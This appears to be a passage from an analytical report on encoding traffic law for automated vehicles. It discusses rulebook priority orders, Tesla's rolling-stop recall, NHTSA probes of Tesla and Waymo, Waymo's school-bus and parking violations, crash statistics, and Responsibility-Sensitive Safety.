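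Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, don't use a fixed order of priority. When the rules can't all hold, their planner looks for Pareto-optimal solutions, which can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. It also computes a probabilistic bound on how often the plan will violate the STL rules, given that other road users behave unpredictably. The planner recovered workable plans in two driving scenarios. In the case of the van, waiting, squeezing past and crossing are all Pareto-optimal, so someone still has to choose among them.

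### Whether people agree with an order

*ScenicRules*, a benchmark by Chang and colleagues, contains 19 rules, which could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. To keep this manageable, the team sorts the rules into seven groups and ranks the groups. Collision avoidance and other safety-critical rules come first, followed by rules on road structure, such as staying on the correct side. Progress and comfort come last. Users can change the ranking to suit the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress may move above road structure, and for a car with weak brakes, the distance rules become more important.

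The team compared its order with the Reasonable Crowd dataset, in which people chose the better trajectory from pairs of possible trajectories in 92 traffic scenarios. The rulebook agreed with the combined human choice on 80.9% of the pairs. A random forest, a machine-learning method trained on such choices, reached 82.3%. The typical annotator agreed about 84% of the time, so the rulebook did nearly as well as an individual person.

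Chang and colleagues then looked for the best order of the groups in each scenario, keeping the safety-critical rules on top. Agreement rose to 86%. Some rise was certain, because they scored each order on the same answers they had chosen it to fit. The more informative result is that about 14% of the choices still didn't fit, even after they tried every possible order of the groups. Some of this must be disagreement among the annotators. Some may come from how the rules are defined, or from people weighing concerns against each other in a way that no strict order can reproduce.

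The definitions affected the results. When the team tested whether the centre of the car, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook changed its choice on 69 pairs and agreement fell by two percentage points. That is about half the gap between the best method, at 82.3%, and the worst, at 78.4%.

In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the ego vehicle. The rulebook selected a swerve because it increased the clearance, but most people wanted the vehicle to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people blamed the pedestrians for the small clearance, and that a rulebook should distinguish violations by who caused them.

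The study left out the rules on progress and comfort because the dataset doesn't support them, so it provides no evidence on whether people would want the car to wait behind the van.

### Who sets the order

The orders in these papers lead to different behaviour at the van.

| Order, from high to low | What the ego vehicle does |
|---|---|
| Censi and colleagues: not being blocked, lane keeping, clearance | Squeezes past |
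| Censi and colleagues: not being blocked, clearance, lane keeping | Crosses the line |
| Halder and colleagues, three rules: collision, progress, lane keeping | Squeezes past, or crosses the line if there is no room |
| Halder and colleagues, twelve rules: distance to obstacles fourth, lane keeping sixth, schedule last | Waits |
| Chang and colleagues: road structure and clearance above progress | Waits |

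Halder and colleagues use two priority orders in the same paper that conflict on how to handle a blocked lane. They chose the shorter one to illustrate the method, so the conflict isn't a mistake, but it shows how easily a researcher can pick an order without meaning to take a position on solid lines.

Censi and colleagues think national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Manufacturers could then set the rest. The only priority the researchers consider beyond discussion is that human safety comes first. Their production rulebook had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen groups.

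In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m in front of the ego vehicle, one in its lane and one in the oncoming lane. The ego vehicle is driving at 9.5 m/s and can brake at up to 3.5 m/s², so it needs 12.9 m to stop and will hit one of them. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the ego vehicle swerves into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gives it more time to slow down. If the rulebook ranks collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault above those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving the wrong way, at a higher impact speed than if it had swerved. A manufacturer that pays for the collisions its cars cause has a reason to prefer the second rulebook, but the people in the vehicles may not share that reason.

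A regulator that published a priority order for the rules would still have to say how to measure each violation and how much to tolerate before a lower-priority rule counts. Otherwise, two manufacturers could follow the same order and build cars that drive differently, one waiting because of a one-centimetre shortfall and the other ignoring it. The regulator would also need to check that cars follow the order. The log kept by Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner would help, because it records how far the car departed from each of the planner's rules in every planning cycle.

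## Tesla's rolling stops and other departures from the traffic code

From October 2020 until early 2022, some Teslas could roll through all-way stops, where drivers from every direction have to stop. No law allowed this, whereas Manas and Paschke wrote their ambulance exception to match the law. Tesla's engineers intended the rolling stops, but in most of the violations that US regulators are investigating now, the software probably did something its designers didn't want.

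### The 2022 recall

The feature belonged to Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, driver-assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. Its history appears in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the notice of a defect that a manufacturer files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent the "rolling stop" to a limited group of early users. With it, a car could pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) without stopping first, on seven conditions:

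1. The driver has enabled the feature in the FSD Beta settings.
2. The car is approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car is travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The car detects no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. The car detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
6. The car has sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the intersection has a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

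If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

According to a Reuters article in Claims Journal, drivers had to opt in to a mode that Tesla called "Assertive", and attention on social media prompted NHTSA to ask questions. Tesla met the agency on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop feature and its operating parameters, and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars. It planned to disable the feature with an over-the-air software update from early February.

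Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that there were no safety issues, because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear and no cars or pedestrians were present. According to the recall report, the car could roll through at almost three times that speed, which would give it about eight times the kinetic energy in a collision. Musk may have been describing a typical rolling stop, while the report gave the maximum speed.

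Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims related to the rolling-stop feature, but this is weak evidence that it was safe. Reuters reported that the number of cars with FSD Beta had grown from a few thousand at the end of September 2021 to nearly 60,000 in January 2022, so most had had the feature for less than four months. The recall report doesn't give the number of rolling stops, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it.

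### Tesla's rule beside the legal one

The stop-sign formula R-IN1 needs only small changes to express the American rule. In the version below, has_stood_still stands for the part of R-IN1 that requires an earlier standstill in front of the line, without the three-second minimum that the Munich group added:

G( passing_stop_line(ego) ∧ at_stop_sign(ego) ⟹ has_stood_still(ego) )

Tesla's version adds an alternative to the duty:

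G( passing_stop_line(ego) ∧ at_stop_sign(ego) ⟹ has_stood_still(ego) ∨ ( enabled(ego) ∧ at_all_way_stop(ego) ∧ speed(ego) < 5.6 mph ∧ ¬moving_car_near(ego) ∧ ¬pedestrian_or_cyclist_near(ego) ∧ clear_sight(ego) ∧ all_limits_at_most_30(ego) ) )

Every drive that satisfies the legal formula also satisfies Tesla's, but some drives satisfy only Tesla's. In the table, all conditions hold except where noted.

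| What the car does | Legal rule | Tesla's rule, as the car evaluates it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops completely, then drives on | Kept | Kept |
| Rolls through an empty all-way stop at 2 mph | Broken | Kept |
| Does the same at 8 mph | Broken | Broken |
| Rolls at 2 mph where only the side road has stop signs | Broken | Broken |
| Rolls at 2 mph past a cyclist it has detected | Broken | Broken |
| Rolls at 2 mph past a cyclist it has missed | Broken | Kept |

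Tesla's rolling-stop rule is at least as precise as the law it departs from. The recall report gives numbers for the car's speed and for the speed limits, but not for "near", "relevant" or "sufficient visibility", though the software must have had some test for each. Tesla also defined a standstill more strictly than the Munich group did. Its rolling stops start at 0.1 mph (0.04 m/s), while the Munich intersection rules count any speed up to 0.1 m/s as a standstill.

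The formula also has the same form as a rule with a lawful exception, such as the green-arrow exception in the Munich group's traffic-light rule. A program that checks trajectories treats both exceptions alike, because the logic doesn't indicate whether a legislature or a manufacturer wrote the part after the "or".

A composite reward can produce rolling stops that nobody specified. Slowing from 2.5 m/s to a standstill and speeding up again, both at 2 m/s², takes 1.25 seconds longer than rolling on. In the invented reward with 0.05 points per second, that delay loses about 0.06 points, so a policy would roll through every stop sign if the penalty for doing so were smaller than that. This would include two-way stops and fast roads, unless another term in the reward prevented it. Tesla's rule, by contrast, applied only under the seven conditions, and the company could disable it without retraining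 anything else.

### Arguments for and against departing

The best argument for the rolling stop is that people stop at the sign to have time to look in each direction, while a car whose cameras cover all directions at once may gain no more information by standing still. Musk's defence, that the car went on only with a clear view and nobody around, is a version of this argument.

Another argument for rolling stops is that human drivers make them too. The Munich group found that drivers who broke the stop-sign rule mostly rolled across the line. A driver following a Tesla may expect it to roll and run into it if it stops completely. Rolling stops also keep traffic moving, although they save each car only a second or so plus any time it would have stood still.

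Tesla's own conditions for the feature weaken the arguments about rear-end collisions and traffic flow. The feature worked only when the car detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection. If a car close behind counted as relevant, the feature was off whenever another driver could have hit the Tesla from behind or had to wait for it. If a following car didn't count, the arguments still apply, but Tesla doesn't make them in its report or give any other reason for the feature.

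The simplest objection to the rolling-stop feature is that it was illegal. Reuters noted that it appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop. The fact that drivers commonly roll through stop signs is a poor defense, because speeding is also common and few people would want software to copy it.

A stronger objection (last row of the table) is that Tesla's version removes the stop when the car believes that nobody is there, including when it is wrong. The legal duty to stop doesn't depend on what the car has detected, so a car that follows the law still stops if it overlooks a cyclist. This objection holds even if rolling is harmless whenever the conditions are truly met. How much it matters depends on how often the cameras miss people, and the recall report contains no figure for that.

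Predictability also matters to pedestrians. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car at a stop sign expects it to stop, but if the cameras have missed the pedestrian, nothing else in the formula makes the car stop.

It is also unclear who authorized Tesla to change the rule. Censi and colleagues would leave such decisions to regulators. Tesla asked drivers, who had to switch the feature on, but not the people crossing the road. A legislature could adopt the seven conditions as they stand, and the software would then comply with the law unchanged.

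### How federal law reached a state traffic offence

In the United States, the states write the traffic codes and their police enforce them against drivers. A car with driver-assistance software still has a driver, so an officer who saw a Tesla roll through a stop sign could ticket the person at the wheel but not the company that programmed the manoeuvre.

Federal law prohibits manufacturers from selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. According to NHTSA, quoted by Reuters, this includes "intentional design choices that are unsafe". The prohibition could therefore cover the rolling stop, even though it worked as designed and "defect" usually refers to something that doesn't.

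The argument therefore rests on crash risk, and the traffic code is only part of the reason to think there is one. *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, states that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Neither the letter nor Tesla's report cites a state law. By the same reasoning, a lawful but dangerous feature would count as a defect, while an unlawful one that harmed nobody might not.

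The letter also states that once a manufacturer has notified NHTSA of a safety defect, it may not sell a vehicle with that defect until the defect is fixed.

Tesla decided on the recall itself and called it voluntary in its report, so no court had to decide whether a rolling stop under the seven conditions posed an unreasonable risk. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla wrote that it had decided that a safety-related defect existed, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement that there were no safety issues. Tesla added on its web page *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that later FSD Beta releases would not contain the feature either.

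### Red lights and opposing lanes

NHTSA opened a much larger investigation of Tesla's software on 7 October 2025. It covers an estimated 2.88 million cars. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports fall into two groups:

- Cars drove into intersections against a red light. Six of these cases ended in crashes, and at least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop.
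- Cars entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs.

These manoeuvres look like failures to detect or interpret a light, a sign or a marking, and there is no evidence that anybody programmed them as exceptions. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about that place caused the errors. Tesla has since taken action to address the problem there.

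In 2022, NHTSA had a short list of the conditions under which a Tesla would pass a stop sign without stopping, but for red lights it has to work out the conditions from complaints and crash reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla what the cars perceived before each crash, whether that perception was accurate, and how the software handles conflicts between the map and the cameras. What the cars perceive and how the software handles these conflicts determine whether a predicate such as "the light is red" evaluates to true.

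By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. The letter ties the alleged defect to the traffic code more directly than the 2022 recall did. It defines the defect as responses to signals, signs or lane markings that may constitute a traffic violation, or that came without adequate warning to the driver. NHTSA still asks Tesla to assess the safety risk, so a violation alone may not be enough for a recall.

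The warnings matter because the driver remains legally responsible for what the car does. NHTSA is examining whether the software acts so unexpectedly that an attentive driver has no time to intervene. Drivers who switched on "Assertive" mode knew that the car might roll through a stop sign, but no driver expects a car to start moving at a red light.

The number of reports doesn't measure how often the software breaks the law, because incidents can go unreported and there is no mileage figure to divide by. NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly miles driven with FSD engaged, and extended the deadline to 23 February 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). In March 2026, Electrek counted the investigation as one of three concurrent investigations into FSD.

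A fatal crash shows how hard it can be to attribute a violation to the software. In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and hit a car turning left, killing the other car's 82-year-old driver. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla's crash report lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Manufacturers must file such a report if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The entry makes the software a likely contributor, but it doesn't establish what the car or the driver did at the sign. The old rolling-stop rule would not have permitted the manoeuvre, because another car was moving through the intersection.

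### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus and wait while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a conflict between two rules of the kind that a rulebook is meant to settle:

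- always (a school bus has its signals on implies stay stopped)
- always (the car is impeding a priority vehicle implies move on)

Buses, including school buses, counted as priority vehicles. When the software classified the car as being in the way of the bus it was yielding to, or of another priority vehicle, the rule about moving on overrode the rule about yielding. Both rules were sensible and deliberate, but nobody intended their combined effect.

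The rule about moving on already existed when the violations began, after an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software more often classified the cars as impeding somebody. A wrong priority between two rules can therefore stay hidden when their conditions rarely hold at the same time, and an update to a different part of the software can expose it.

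Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The report doesn't give those rates, but Waymo still issued the recall, so it didn't treat human drivers' violations as an excuse.

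*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a further violation in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent a remote assistant a prompt to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five cars driven by people also passed the bus.

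The new priority order could not have prevented this. A rule about buses with active signals is vacuously satisfied once the software has recorded the signals as off. In this case a person supplied the incorrect value, but a camera could also supply one.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the software. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The problem may have largely gone away, but that period includes the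 summer holidays, and a count of citations leaves out violations that were not cited.

Waymo has also recalled cars for entering closed roads. It issued one recall in June 2026 because cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled 4,488 cars after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo has no final fix yet and is keeping the cars off freeways, so for now they satisfy the rule about closed freeway lanes vacuously.

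### Speed settings

Speeding can be deliberate or accidental, and a video of the car doesn't show which. Ordinary cruise control lets a driver choose a speed above the limit, and the driver is responsible for that choice. A robotaxi has no driver, so if its software allows it to exceed the limit by some amount, the company has chosen to break the law by that amount.

A petition that NHTSA received in September 2026 alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and lists three videos as evidence. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), the agency had not decided by mid-October whether to open a full investigation.

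If the allegation is true, the cars may be following a speed setting that ignores school zones, or their software may fail to detect that the lower limit is in force. In the second case, a car could break the law even if its speed rule were correct. School-zone limits often apply only at certain hours, so a formula needs a predicate for the time of day as well as one for the place. Tesla could change a setting quickly but would need better maps or perception to fix the detection failure.

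### Parking tickets and California's notices

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, compared with 589 in all of 2024. Growth in the fleet explains part of the rise. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports total fines of $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. The most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in zones reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. Others included double parking and blocking bike lanes.

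Herger, who blogs in favour of automated driving, argues that the term "illegal parking" is misleading because the cars stop to let passengers in and out, and legal spaces close to where people want to go are nearly impossible to find. This argument from necessity also applies to delivery vans. A Waymo spokesperson said the company pays the tickets through a city programme for fleets and is working on its parking.

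Whether these violations are deliberate depends on how the software chooses where to stop. If it accepts an illegal spot whenever the nearest legal one is too far away, Waymo has ranked the passenger's convenience above the parking rules, much as Tesla ranked a smoother drive above the stop sign. If the software misreads kerb markings, the violations are mistakes. Either explanation could account for the concentration of tickets in a few places, including 577 at one address near Pier 39.

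A fine works like the weight on a rule violation in a composite reward. An operator that earns more from a convenient pick-up than it expects to pay in fines has a financial reason to keep stopping illegally. A recall removes the behaviour altogether, but NHTSA's defect powers probably don't cover most parking offences, because a badly parked car seldom poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

Since 1 July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a Notice of AV Noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks the state's vehicle code or a local traffic law (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). The notices cover moving violations such as running red lights and failing to yield to pedestrians. The manufacturer must report each notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer considers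 the behaviour dangerous and asks for a priority review.

The department can restrict a fleet's size, service area, speeds and operating conditions. Such a restriction works more like a constraint than a price, because the company can't pay to avoid it.

To issue a notice, an officer needs to show only that the car broke a rule, whether because an engineer planned the violation, a prediction was wrong or a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. If Tesla's cars had been driverless, officers could have issued notices for their rolling stops. Meeting the seven conditions would have been no defence, because the officer applies the first formula and not the second.

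## Collisions and hazards that full compliance leaves

An automated car can crash without breaking any traffic rule. Another road user may have broken one, or the car may have driven legally but unwisely, met a hazard that the traffic code doesn't mention, or surprised the driver behind by doing what the code requires. The law deals with some of these cases through a general duty of care, which is much harder to formalize than a speed limit.

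### A child who steps out

Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h, the usual limit in German towns, and a child steps out from behind a parked van 15 m ahead. The car covers 13.9 m per second, so a driver who needs 1 second to react has 1.1 m left when the brakes begin to act. With braking at 8 m/s², the speed on reaching the child follows from

v_impact² = v² − 2 · a · (distance left after reacting) = 13.9² − 2 · 8 · 1.1 ≈ 175

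This gives a speed of 13.2 m/s, or 48 km/h. An automated car with the 0.3-second reaction time from the Munich motorway study has 10.8 m left to brake. The table also includes a wet road, where braking takes twice the distance.

| Driver | Speed | Road | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, reacts in 1 s | 50 km/h | Dry | 25.9 m | 48 km/h |
| Automated, reacts in 0.3 s | 50 km/h | Dry | 16.2 m | 16 km/h |
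| Automated, reacts in 0.3 s | 50 km/h | Wet | 28.3 m | 37 km/h |
| Automated, reacts in 0.3 s | 40 km/h | Dry | 11.0 m | Stops in time |
| Human, reacts in 1 s | 30 km/h | Dry | 12.7 m | Stops in time |

All five cars keep to the speed limit, and the Munich intersection rules do not cover pedestrians. The reward built from the UK Highway Code would even count the cars that hit the child as passing, because it only checks whether a car begins braking.

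A designer could add a rule that the car must be able to stop before any point where a hidden person might step out. On a dry road, the car could then drive at up to 47 km/h if the nearest such point is 15 m away, but only 24 km/h at 5 m and 13 km/h at 2 m. A street lined with parked cars nearly always has a hiding place 2 m ahead, so the rule would usually hold the car to about 13 km/h there. Someone therefore has to decide how high the probability of a hidden child must be before the car slows down, and the speed limit doesn't help with that decision.

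A similar crash happened in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school during drop-off. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone was only 40 feet (12 m) away. Waymo argues that a human driver could not have slowed as quickly.

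The formula above gives a rough estimate of the effect of a lower speed. The Waymo was well within its speed limit when it braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is only 225, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph before it reached the child.

### Hazards the code doesn't mention

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while pulling over. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis of responsibility for AI systems, the robotaxi reached 7 mph because its software had misclassified the crash.

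The StVO requires drivers to move aside promptly after a crash with minor damage, but also to find out the consequences of a crash and help the injured. An engineer can formalize the duty to move aside with predicates that a planner already has. The other duties need a predicate such as "somebody is under the car", which engineers are unlikely to write before such a crash has happened.

A simple rule against moving after a collision would have prevented the dragging, but it can also cause harm. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked, ran over his foot at 4 mph, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency services lifted the vehicle. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its software less likely to move after a crash because of the Cruise incident.

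### Surprised drivers behind

In Phoenix in December 2025, a Waymo braked and changed lanes because a dog had entered the road, and another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The other driver may not have expected the braking. Under R_G2, the Munich rule against unnecessary braking, hard braking for a dog is a violation. Whether this crash counts as one without a violation therefore depends on the formula used to check compliance.

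Full stops could have the same effect, judging by the argument for Tesla's rolling stops. Understanding AI counted 24 crashes in seven months in which another vehicle ran into a Waymo waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. But drivers also run into human-driven cars waiting at lights, so the count alone doesn't show whether Waymos are hit more often.

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with average human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 169 front-to-rear crashes with injuries over that distance, and Waymo's cars had 88, a reduction of 48%. For crashes between vehicles at intersections, the reduction was 96% (15 instead of 404).

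The 169 crashes include those in which the human driver hits the car ahead and those in which someone hits the human driver from behind. Each crash normally has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the average driver would be struck in about 85 of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that in US rear-end crashes involving an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, automated cars strike another vehicle about once for every eight times they are struck. At that ratio, Waymo's cars would have been struck in about 78 of their 88 crashes.

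Waymo's cars thus seem to get hit from behind about as often as human drivers do, while rarely hitting anyone from behind themselves. The comparison is rough because Jang's ratio covers several companies from 2021 to 2024, but it is evidence against the idea that lawful, cautious driving greatly increases rear-end crashes.

### The share of crashes without a violation

No agency publishes how often automated cars in crashes had obeyed every traffic rule. The closest substitute is Understanding AI's review of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and resulted in an injury or airbag deployment.

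| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo, for example by crossing into its lane | 12 |
| Others crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear fault | 4 |

In 72 of the 78 crashes (92%), somebody else ran into the Waymo. In the worst crash, a Waymo was pulling into a car park when a motorcycle struck it from behind. The rider was thrown into the path of another car and died.

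A vehicle that is hit by another may itself have broken a rule. At least one Waymo was standing in a no-stopping zone when another vehicle hit it. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just after an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A check against the Munich rule R_I1, which forbids stopping on a motorway, would have identified this violation.

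If these two are the only violations, the Waymo broke no rule in 76 of the 78 crashes, or 97%. A stricter count would also exclude the four unclear cases, six hits during pick-ups or drop-offs, and two crashes in which the Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there, leaving about 65 crashes, or 83%. The actual share in this sample is probably between 83% and 97%.

An earlier review of 45 serious Waymo crashes found a similar pattern. The Waymo was not moving in 24, and another vehicle hit it from behind in seven more, according to Futurism's *Wreck Less*. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* names a front wheel that came off in Austin as the clearest case of Waymo's own fault, and driving rules don't cover that kind of mechanical failure.

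These counts depend on descriptions written by the companies. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from such descriptions. The recorded contact areas showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. The descriptions might mislead human readers too. Tesla redacts the descriptions in its reports, so nobody outside the company can make the same count for its robotaxis.

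Waymo's published comparison also omits the freeway crash because it counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, to match police data on human drivers. This is reasonable for comparing rates, but it leaves out harm that a badly placed car causes to others without contact.

### How many crashes rule-keeping could prevent

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined more than 5,000 police-reported crashes between human drivers. Its *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) estimates that automated cars would avoid about a third of these crashes if the cars took the same risks as people. Errors of perception alone caused 23% of the crashes, and drunk, sick or sleeping drivers caused another 10%. The researchers assumed that automated cars would prevent all of these.

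Planning and decision errors contributed to about 40% of the crashes. These include speeding and illegal manoeuvres, but also driving too fast for the conditions, which can happen below the speed limit. Lawful planning alone would therefore prevent less than 40% of the crashes, but the study doesn't report the exact share. Drunk driving is also illegal, but an automated car complies with that rule however it drives.

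IIHS concluded that automated cars would have to do more than obey the law, for example by driving more slowly than people do where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor.

The first large results show a much bigger reduction in crashes than the third estimated in 2020. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The 2020 estimate assumed automated cars would have human attitudes to risk, so the gap suggests that Waymo's cars take fewer risks than people do.

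The same company receives thousands of parking tickets and has passed stopped school buses, so perfect compliance can't explain its fleet's low crash rate. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers while often breaking some rules, and a compliance score would not have predicted this fleet's crash rate.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model of careful driving behind the distance formula discussed earlier, tries to cover part of what the traffic code leaves open. Hekmatnejad and colleagues list four principles:

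- Keep enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes abruptly.
- Leave other cars room to respond when moving sideways or cutting in.
- Respect right of way, but remember that it "is given not taken".
- Be cautious where something blocks the view, because a child might be behind a parked car.

A car that follows RSS may be in a crash but should never cause one. If all vehicles followed the model, they would not collide with each other, at least under its assumptions about braking and reaction times. After a crash, courts and insurers can use the model to identify who broke the rules. A car that follows the model also doesn't have to guard against every possible mistake by others.

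Hekmatnejad and colleagues translated only the first two principles into STL. The child behind the van falls under the fourth, which requires deciding how likely it is that a child is hidden there and how fast the child might move.

The main objection to RSS is that a car can avoid blame without avoiding harm. Suppose two cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the one behind keeps the 16 m that RSS requires with the Munich values. The car ahead hits a fallen tree and stops instantly. The car behind travels 9 m before its brakes act and has 7 m left to brake, so it hits the wreck at about 99 km/h. Under RSS it is not to blame, because the car ahead decelerated harder than the maximum braking that RSS assumes. If the car behind had kept 54 m, the distance German drivers learn to keep at this speed, it would have stopped just in time.

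RSS sets a minimum distance. A planner may keep more, but it needs a reason other than RSS to do so. In the rulebook experiment with two oncoming vehicles, ranking collisions by fault led the planner to choose a harder impact.

Driving benchmarks also assign blame for collisions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adopts the fault categories of the nuPlan benchmark, under which a collision is not the ego vehicle's fault if it was stationary or if another vehicle hit it from behind. A policy trained only to avoid at-fault collisions is therefore not penalized when it brakes sharply for no reason and the car behind hits it. The one exception is that any contact with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user counts as the ego vehicle's fault, so the policy has a reason to slow down near the parked van.

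### Standards that go beyond the code

Traffic codes contain general duties as well as specific ones. Section 1(2) of the StVO requires road users not to harm or endanger anyone, and not to hinder or annoy others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. Section 3(2a) requires drivers to rule out any danger to children, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. Under section 11(3), a driver who has priority must give it up if the traffic situation requires it.

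The Munich group turned parts of section 1(2) into rules on driving too slowly and on merging traffic. Each rule covers one situation, but the duty in section 1(2) also applies in situations nobody has listed. An engineer could encode the whole duty as "always (no harm)", but that formula is violated only once harm has occurred, so it gives the planner no guidance at 15 m. A car that is hit while stopped at a red light also violates it.

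Under British law, a driver is careless if their driving falls below what a competent and careful driver would do, even if they broke no specific rule. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to machines, requiring the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires that an automated vehicle be capable of complying with traffic law and of coming to a safe stop if its system fails, but sets no general standard of careful driving.

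Measuring the British standard is difficult because crash statistics describe average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The IIHS categories allow a rough check. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. If a careful and competent driver avoided every crash that involved incapacity, perception errors alone or bad planning, at most 73% of the benchmark crashes would disappear. That would leave about 1.0 per million miles, which is still higher than Waymo's rate. The estimate mixes two different samples of crashes, but it probably removes more crashes than a careful driver could avoid, since other people cause some of them.

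A good average doesn't show whether the car in Santa Monica drove carefully. A court would ask whether a careful driver passing a school at drop-off time would have gone slower than 17 mph, and no statistic can settle that. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith made a similar point to Understanding AI about cars that stop in bad places. One can judge a stop by whether it was lawful or by asking "would a taxi stop here?" A formula can check whether the stop was lawful if the map is right.

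### Rules on blocking emergency crews

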